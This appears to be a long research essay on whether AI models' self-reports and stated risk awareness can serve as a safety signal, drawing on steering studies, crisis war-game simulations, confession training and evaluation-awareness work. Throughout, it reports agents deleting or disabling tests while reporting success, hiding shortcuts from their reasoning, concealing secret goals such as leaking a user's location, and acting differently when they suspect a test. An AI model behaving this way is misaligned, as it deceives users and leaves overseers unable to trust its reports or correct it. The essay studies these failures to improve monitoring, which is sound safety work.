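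The balloon results deserve less weight than the card results. The researchers read each choice from the probabilities the model gave to possible numbers. In the balloon task, bare numbers received only about 4% of the total probability, because the models usually began their answers some other way. The balloon scores therefore describe answers the models would rarely have written.

### The shortcut check

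Instructions for the task changed both choices and self-reports, so they seemed to be an exception. But an instruction like "Flip as many cards as possible" may push a model towards large numbers without changing its attitude to risk. The researchers therefore built 12 shortcut vectors for features such as large quantities, the wording of the task, the answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed the part of each steering vector that overlapped with them. For a single shortcut *q* of length 1, this means replacing the steering vector *v* with *v* − (*v* · *q*)*q*.

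After this, the task instructions had only 32% of their original effect on behaviour, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random vectors. Most of the drop came from removing the cues about quantity.

In the card game, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so the check may have removed part of what it was supposed to measure. The researchers accept that the cues may belong to the intended strategy. However, vectors from the model's own choices also led to larger numbers, and they kept 74% of their effect. The check evidently doesn't remove every influence on the number of cards, so the instructions probably worked largely through a shortcut.

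I am less convinced that the own-choice vectors capture an attitude to risk. The rounds used to build them differed in the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, and the model's choices depended on those differences. The rounds in which it chose many cards were presumably those with better odds or bigger gains. Adding the vector may therefore make the model treat a dangerous round as a favourable one, instead of making it more willing to accept danger. In that case its self-report should stay the same, because underestimating the danger gives it no reason to describe itself as a risk-taker.

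This would also explain why the vectors kept only 7% of their effect when moved between the card game and the balloon task, in either direction. The researchers could test this explanation by asking the steered model how likely it is to hit a loss card. If the estimate falls, the vector is changing how the model assesses the odds.

### Making report and choice disagree

The vectors that moved choices and those that moved self-reports pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so the researchers could combine them. They mixed a choice vector *B* and a self-report vector *S* as (1 − *β*)*B* ± *βS*, with *β* between 0.3 and 0.7, and rescaled the result. With a plus sign, report and choice moved together in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89%, depending on the model), so a model could describe itself as more cautious while turning more cards.

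The researchers conclude that self-report is at best a weak signal of behaviour and is easy to tamper with. The claim about tampering is well supported, at least for someone with access to the model's internals. But this experiment alone doesn't show that the signal is weak, because reports that can be altered by steering may still be accurate when nobody has interfered with the model. Testing how informative a model's reports normally are requires comparing its reports and choices without steering, as Kocielnik and colleagues did.

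Reports and choices were also only partly separate. Removing the relevant directions from the whole computation reduced the effects on both by much more than removing them from the steering vector alone. Some later processing may therefore contribute to both, although the researchers warn that the removal may simply have disrupted the model's ability to produce answers.

### Models trained to take risks

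*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence on the other side. It found that models trained to behave in a certain way, such as choosing risky gambles, can describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the gambling experiment with Gemma-2-9B. They trained it to make choices such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Then they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100, and how it had been trained to choose between lotteries. They classified all of its answers as correct descriptions of the training.

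Bozoukov and colleagues got the same result by training a small change to one layer of the model. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, their method would train 2,000 numbers instead of a million. They also trained a single steering vector to make the model give the answers in the training data, and this vector changed all the self-descriptions too.

The published scores cover only what the model said about itself, and they don't include Gemma's answers before training, so the 100% has no direct baseline. Bozoukov and colleagues provide a rough baseline from another model. When they steered it with vectors from training on insecure code, only 10% to 11% of its answers about risk counted as matching. Training on risky choices therefore probably changed Gemma's self-descriptions a great deal.

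*Looking Inward* (2024) similarly reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same data. When further training changed the models' behaviour, their predictions changed with it. Models' self-descriptions can therefore be linked to their behaviour, at least after suitable training.

### How the results might fit together

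A model's behaviour may shape its self-description more easily than the reverse. Training a model on choices changes how it describes itself, while giving it descriptions of a risk-taker mostly changes what it says, and its choices less. *Representational Control* notes that people's attitudes can likewise shift to match what they have done, and suggests that training may strengthen an initially weak link between what a model says and what it does.

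The size of the difference probably also matters. A model trained to prefer the gamble every time has a strong, consistent habit to report, whereas in the work of Kocielnik and colleagues, the self-reports had to track small differences between runs of the same model. A questionnaire might therefore reveal that a model has been trained to gamble but fail to predict which of its runs will be reckless.

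Two steering results appear to conflict. A vector trained to produce risky choices changed Gemma's self-descriptions, but in four other models, vectors taken from the model's own card choices hardly changed them. This may be because training on many gambles rewards a general preference for risk, while sorting rounds by the model's own choices, as I suggested, mostly picks out rounds that look favourable. The models, tasks and methods all differed, so only a direct comparison in one model could confirm this.

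How specific the self-report is also seems to matter. A model's confidence about a particular factual question, stated in a separate prompt, helped predict whether it would decline to answer that question. A general attitude to risk is much less specific to any single decision.

### Credit, blame and choices in pairs

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) looked at a different kind of self-report, in which agents judged their own responsibility for the result of a risky decision. The study compared 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, with 764 people who had played the same game.

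The player chooses one of nine locations. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. A predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and an attack takes away 10 points. Players have to learn the odds from experience. After 120 rounds alone, each agent played 60 rounds with a partner. Both chose privately, and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices. Afterwards, each agent said how much of the credit or blame belonged to it.

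Agents and people both moved towards their partners' preferred locations, and both claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures. People whose choices took more account of their partner showed less of this self-serving bias (a correlation of −0.25). In the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once Okada and colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. They conclude that the agents' judgements of responsibility were largely unrelated to their willingness to compromise, and they caution against relying on such reports for oversight.

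People and the agents differ less than this suggests, because the human correlation also shrank after the same adjustment, to −0.13. The agents split responsibility equally on 74% of rounds, which left little variation in which any correlation could appear.

Agents judged themselves more responsible when they had made the riskier choice, and this effect was about as large as it was in people. They could describe their part in the last round reasonably well, but their descriptions gave little indication of how far they would accommodate their partners.

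In the same study, describing an agent as bold or cautious did affect its risk-taking. Okada and colleagues put a sentence or two about risk in the system prompt, without mentioning the game. When playing alone, agents described as leaning towards "the bolder option" chose location 7.2 on average, and the predator caught them in 58% of rounds. Agents with the "risk-averse" persona chose location 3.1 on average and were caught in 15% of rounds.

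These personas described what the agent intended to do whenever a choice involved risk, so they were more like instructions than Han and colleagues' self-control persona was. Llama 3.3 70B may also be unusually responsive, since it was one of the two models whose self-reports held up across separate conversations.

The behaviour of the "risk-averse" agents didn't match the literal meaning of their persona description. It described the best choice as the one with the highest average payoff and said the agent would weigh gains and losses evenly, with no mention of avoiding risk. Agents with this persona earned 7.7 points per round, compared with 14.7 for the bold agents. Okada and colleagues labelled the persona risk-averse because of how the agents behaved in an earlier trial. When they tried personas that did recommend safety, the agents stayed at location 1 in every round. A description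 can therefore shift risk-taking dependably, but how much risk the agent will take can only be learned by watching it play.

### From card games to crises

These experiments isolate risk-taking much better than a crisis game does, but they leave out most of what makes a crisis hard. In the card game, the player makes a single choice and no opponent responds. The steering experiments used small open models because they require access to a model's activations. The match between self-description and behaviour may be closer or weaker in larger models. The 11 models in the June study were mostly larger, but newer ones have since replaced many of them, and that study also used short tasks without tools or an opponent.

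The lack of transfer between tasks is the most discouraging result for predicting behaviour in a crisis. A vector that controls a model's card choices has almost no effect on how it pumps a balloon, so there is little reason to expect either task to predict when a model will threaten a city. Attitudes to risk may be specific to the task. A general questionnaire would then be unsuitable for predicting behaviour in a crisis, even if it predicted gambling well.

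The results suggest how to ask better questions. Before a game like Payne's, a researcher could describe specific positions and ask what the model would do in each, such as whether it would stop short of a nuclear strike if it were about to lose the game on territory. The same model should then play from those positions many times, in new conversations that don't include its answers. Because losing players escalate more, the test should include both winning and losing positions, to show whether the model's stated intentions predict anything beyond that tendency.

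## Whether stated awareness can be used as a safety signal

Such a test could show that a model's stated intentions predict its moves, but how reliable they need to be depends on what someone uses them for. An operator might take the model's statements as reassurance that it will be careful. A monitoring system might treat them as an alarm and pass the decision to a person. A developer might count them as evidence when deciding whether to deploy the model.

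### The error each use can least afford

A supervisor who reads a model's warning that a strike would be a catastrophe may relax because the model seems to understand the stakes, while one who sees no warning may relax because the model seems to have found nothing wrong. Both then check less, so the most serious error is a dangerous action that follows reassuring text, which they are less likely to catch.

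An alarm adds checks instead of removing them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that detects worrying behaviour and triggers automated safeguards or human review. If other safeguards stay in place, they may still catch a danger that the alarm misses. False alarms then do the most damage, because reviewers have limited time and tend to stop reading carefully when almost every alert is false.

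However, if an organisation stops checking decisions that raise no alarm, it is treating the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, and misses become the worst error again. Misses could be common, since many of the attacks Järviniemi and colleagues studied came with no explicit reasoning about harm.

When developers decide to deploy a model, they assume it will keep behaving as it did in tests. Random errors tend to average out over many tests, but an error that all the tests share does not. If a model voices risk and holds back only when it thinks someone is assessing it, thousands of test results will all make it look safer than it is. Developers can reduce this danger by combining different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to make the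 model misbehave.

### What a warning is worth when danger is rare

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them dangerous. It voices concern before 40 of the dangerous decisions but also before half of the safe ones, so it voices concern mostly before safe decisions.

| Invented data | Voices concern | Silent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous decisions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe decisions | 475 | 475 | 950 |
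| Share that are dangerous | 7.8% | 2.1% | 5% |

Here, 5% of decisions are dangerous, and the model warns before 80% of dangerous decisions and 50% of safe ones. A warning raises the chance of danger to only 7.8%, because safe decisions are so common that the ones with warnings far outnumber the dangerous ones. Without a warning, the chance falls to 2.1%. The increase after a warning depends on the ratio of the two warning rates, which is 1.6. A warning multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio, from 1:19 to 1.6:19.

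If the model warned before only 5% of the safe decisions, the ratio would be 16. There would be about 48 false alarms alongside the 40 true ones, so the chance of danger would be 46% after a warning and 1.1% without one. The model would still catch the same number of dangers, so all of the improvement would come from fewer false alarms.

Whether stated awareness helps a reviewer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a review always catches the danger, reviewing a decision is worthwhile when the chance of danger multiplied by the harm from missing it is greater than the burden of the review.

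| Invented data | 50% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per danger found, after a warning | 13 | 2.2 |
| Reviews per danger found, after silence | 49 | 91 |

With 50% false alarms, the warning changes what the reviewer should do only if preventing a harm is worth between 13 and 49 reviews. Below that range, no review is justified, and above it, the reviewer should review everything. With 5% false alarms, the range widens to about 2 to 91 reviews.

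A nuclear strike is far above both ranges. A person should check every such order whatever the model wrote, even if the warning signal were better. Stated concern is more useful for deciding which ordinary agent work to check, since nobody has time to check all of it and most mistakes can be undone.

Dangerous decisions may also be rarer than 5%. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely overstated their success in around 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in around another 2%. If 2% of the invented decisions were dangerous, a decision that triggered a warning would have a 3% chance of being dangerous at a false-alarm rate of 50%, and a 25% chance at a rate of 5%.

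### Why the text is worth reading anyway

Written reasoning is easy to examine, since another model can search thousands of transcripts for passages that a person can then check. It also sometimes reveals what a model's final answer leaves out. In one of Zhang's sessions, an agent updating software tests wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing one. In its summary for the user, it listed the tests as converted, with a tick beside them. Someone who read only the summary would have had to inspect the code to find the deletion.

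In other sessions, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. An operator who took this reasoning as reassurance would have been wrong, but it would have worked as an alarm because the agents named the act before doing it. Stated awareness can therefore be useful even when it poorly matches conduct, as long as the reader treats it as a reason to check what the agent does.

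An organisation that records what its agents write and what they then do can also calculate how often warnings came before trouble, and stop relying on the warnings if that rate is too low.

### Training models to report their own faults

Developers can try to train a model to report honestly on itself rather than rely on whatever it happens to write. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to add a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward for its answer.

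Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Once it has cheated, it can point to the trick, and a grader can check an admitted fault more easily than it can find a hidden one. If an honest confession satisfies the grader more than half the time and a false one only half the time, the model earns more reward on average by confessing honestly.

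One test of the idea used a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put the required word count after each sentence regardless of the actual length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%.

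In a crisis, the main limit of confessions is that they come after the event, so they can help people investigate a strike but not prevent it. Barak and colleagues also report that confessions fail more often when the model broke a rule out of confusion than when it did so on purpose. A model that has underestimated a danger can't confess an error it hasn't detected, so the training helps least with the kind of error that Claude raised as a concern in Payne's tournament.

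Because a confession follows a fixed format, it can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which free reasoning might reveal. In the first comparisons, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. Barak and colleagues point out that many of these tests were about the influence of hints or biases rather than wrongdoing, so they suited the method poorly.

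Training a model to admit small mistakes can also make it admit to secret goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a secret goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told them to keep the goal confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the trained model almost always admitted it. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no secret goal. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals detected with the share of confessions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98.

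Li and colleagues found that the training did not significantly change how often the model completed its secret goals, so its admissions helped detect those goals but gave no assurance that it wouldn't pursue them. Half of the runs had a secret goal, which made a confession more likely to be true than it would be if such goals were rare. If only one run in 1,000 had one, and the model confessed in 98% of those runs and 1% of the rest, about one confession in eleven would be true.

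The secret goals were in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat something it could still read. Li and colleagues warn that the results might not hold for goals learned in training, which a model may be unable to put into words. They also tested questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to report the true answer, which it did not believe, removed most of the benefit, while training it to report its belief restored much of it. The method seems to teach a model to state what it believes, so its statements can be sincere and still wrong.

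Honesty training can have side effects. After such training, Li and colleagues' model followed the operator 61% of the time when the operator's instructions conflicted with a user's, down from 72%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a separate honest persona in a small set of extra weights. These weights are switched off while the model does its normal work, so training them can't change how it behaves during that work.

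### When training penalises the words

Confession training rewards accurate statements whatever they admit. A developer who instead penalises a model for what it admits may lose those admissions as a safety signal. Google came across an example by accident in a small training run, separate from any production model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

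Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model saying less about each shortcut. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

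Training can produce this result without any plan to deceive. Suppose, using invented values, that a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.3 points on average because it often fails, and mentioning a shortcut carries a 0.5-point penalty. A mentioned shortcut then earns 0.5 points, while an unmentioned one still earns 1. Some runs will happen not to mention the shortcut, and training will strengthen whatever produced them because they score higher. A larger penalty makes mentioned shortcuts rarer, but it can't make honest work score higher than unmentioned shortcuts, because it applies to neither.

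A similar run supports this explanation. The grader could no longer see the model's reasoning in that run, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so continued training alone does not explain the decline in the other run.

Training a model on its stated awareness of risk could make that awareness less useful as a safety signal. If developers penalised a model for writing that a strike was dangerous and then ordering it, they might get fewer strikes, or the same strikes without the warning. Rewarding warnings would be no safer, because a model could earn the reward by warning before every decision. Its false-alarm rate would then approach 100%, and its warnings would no longer distinguish dangerous decisions from safe ones.

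Confessions are exposed to an indirect form of this pressure. The argument that they are honest assumes that the model keeps the reward for its answer after confessing. If developers used confessions to find bad answers and then cut the reward for them, the model could get more reward by staying silent. A similar problem could arise if an agent lost the task whenever it reported doubts before acting. Developers can still act on the reports, by fixing a faulty test or blocking an action, but they should not use them to set the reward for the task.

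### When the model suspects a test

Simulations have another weakness as evidence about deployment, which no change to the reward for honesty can remove. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If researchers ran 1,000 simulated crises at that rate and saw no dangerous action, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous action was below about 0.3%, provided that suspicion made no difference to the model's behaviour. If the model behaved differently when it had no suspicion, only the 40 runs without suspicion would be evidence of that behaviour, and the limit would rise to about 7%. Even this assumes that the 40 runs were otherwise typical, and they might have been the simplest ones.

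A model can consider that it is being tested without this affecting its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These percentages came from tools that examine a model's internal state, so they can include suspicion that the model never wrote down. They don't show whether the suspicion made the choices safer or more dangerous, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

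A model's belief about what a test measures may matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. In the tests, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle partway through a long task and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was widest for those that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed them substantially, in opposite directions.

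*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a small experiment in which models had an opportunity to cheat on a task. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. However, the added sentence also hinted at the objective. The experiment used the wording that had looked most revealing in earlier work, and the author calls the results very tentative.

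A model's guess about the purpose of a crisis game could distort the results. A model that treats the game as a test of strategy has a reason to press its advantage, while one that treats it as a test of safety has a reason to mention the danger and hold back. Statements and actions would then match because both followed from that guess. Researchers could ask each model after each run what it thought the game was testing, then check whether its warnings still predict its actions among runs where it gave the same answer.

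Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between tests and real use because OpenAI has records of real use. There are no such records for nuclear crises, and collecting them would be too dangerous, so researchers can't check whether a model that behaves well in a simulation would also behave well in a real crisis.

### Checks before anyone relies on it

An overseer can usually see that a crisis is tense without reading the model's thoughts, so a warning should predict something beyond that. In the invented example, the model might warn whenever a situation is tense. The 7.8% would then be the rate of danger in tense situations, and an informed overseer would learn nothing new from the warning. Replaying identical positions would show whether the warning adds information, and whether danger is more or less likely when the model gives one. In Touchent's board game, Claude Sonnet launched less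 often when it used moral language, so an alarm triggered by that language would have picked out mostly the safer runs.

The relationship between stated awareness and action also has to hold when the deadline or wording changes. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in Payne's deadline games than in his open-ended ones, so error rates measured without a deadline might be badly wrong for games with one. Researchers should run the same positions with and without a deadline, in several phrasings and languages, and report the results for each version separately, because an average could hide a version in which the warnings stop.

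Anyone who uses the signal needs to know its false-alarm and miss rates, with margins of error. The miss rate is harder to establish because dangerous decisions are scarce. In the invented example, the signal missed 10 of 50 dangerous decisions, or 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The false-alarm rate is based on 950 decisions, so its range is only 47% to 53%. Researchers can narrow the range for misses by writing extra dangerous scenarios, provided that they use the real frequency of danger when they calculate how likely a warning is to indicate danger. The people who label decisions as dangerous should not see the model's statements, since an alarming statement could influence the label.

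Finally, reading the model's statements should work better than watching what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, including tests for lying under pressure and for giving in to a user who disagrees. They then checked whether each model could tell in which conditions it would misbehave more.

| What the prediction used | Average correlation with behaviour |
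|---|---|
| The model's own prediction, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Its measured behaviour in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| The measured behaviour of other models in the same tests | 0.53 |

The models' predictions reflected some knowledge of how AI agents behave, but little that was specific to the model itself. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. An operator who asked a model about its own risk would therefore get an answer biased towards reassurance.

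The models made these predictions outside the task, so the results are weaker evidence against an alarm based on what a model writes while it works. The table also gives reason for caution about behavioural tests, because a model's behaviour in imitation scenarios predicted little on average. It was a much better predictor on agentic misalignment, where an agent may harm the people it works for. The correlation there was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the model's own prediction. This is probably the closest of the nine sets to a crisis simulation, but it is only one set.

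A fair comparison in a crisis game would give two groups of researchers the same budget to predict a model's moves. One group would read and score the model's warnings, and the other would replay similar positions and count how often the model strikes. Both would then predict its moves in positions that neither had seen. If the count predicted those moves as well as the warnings did, an overseer should prefer the count, because it doesn't depend on how the model describes what it is doing.
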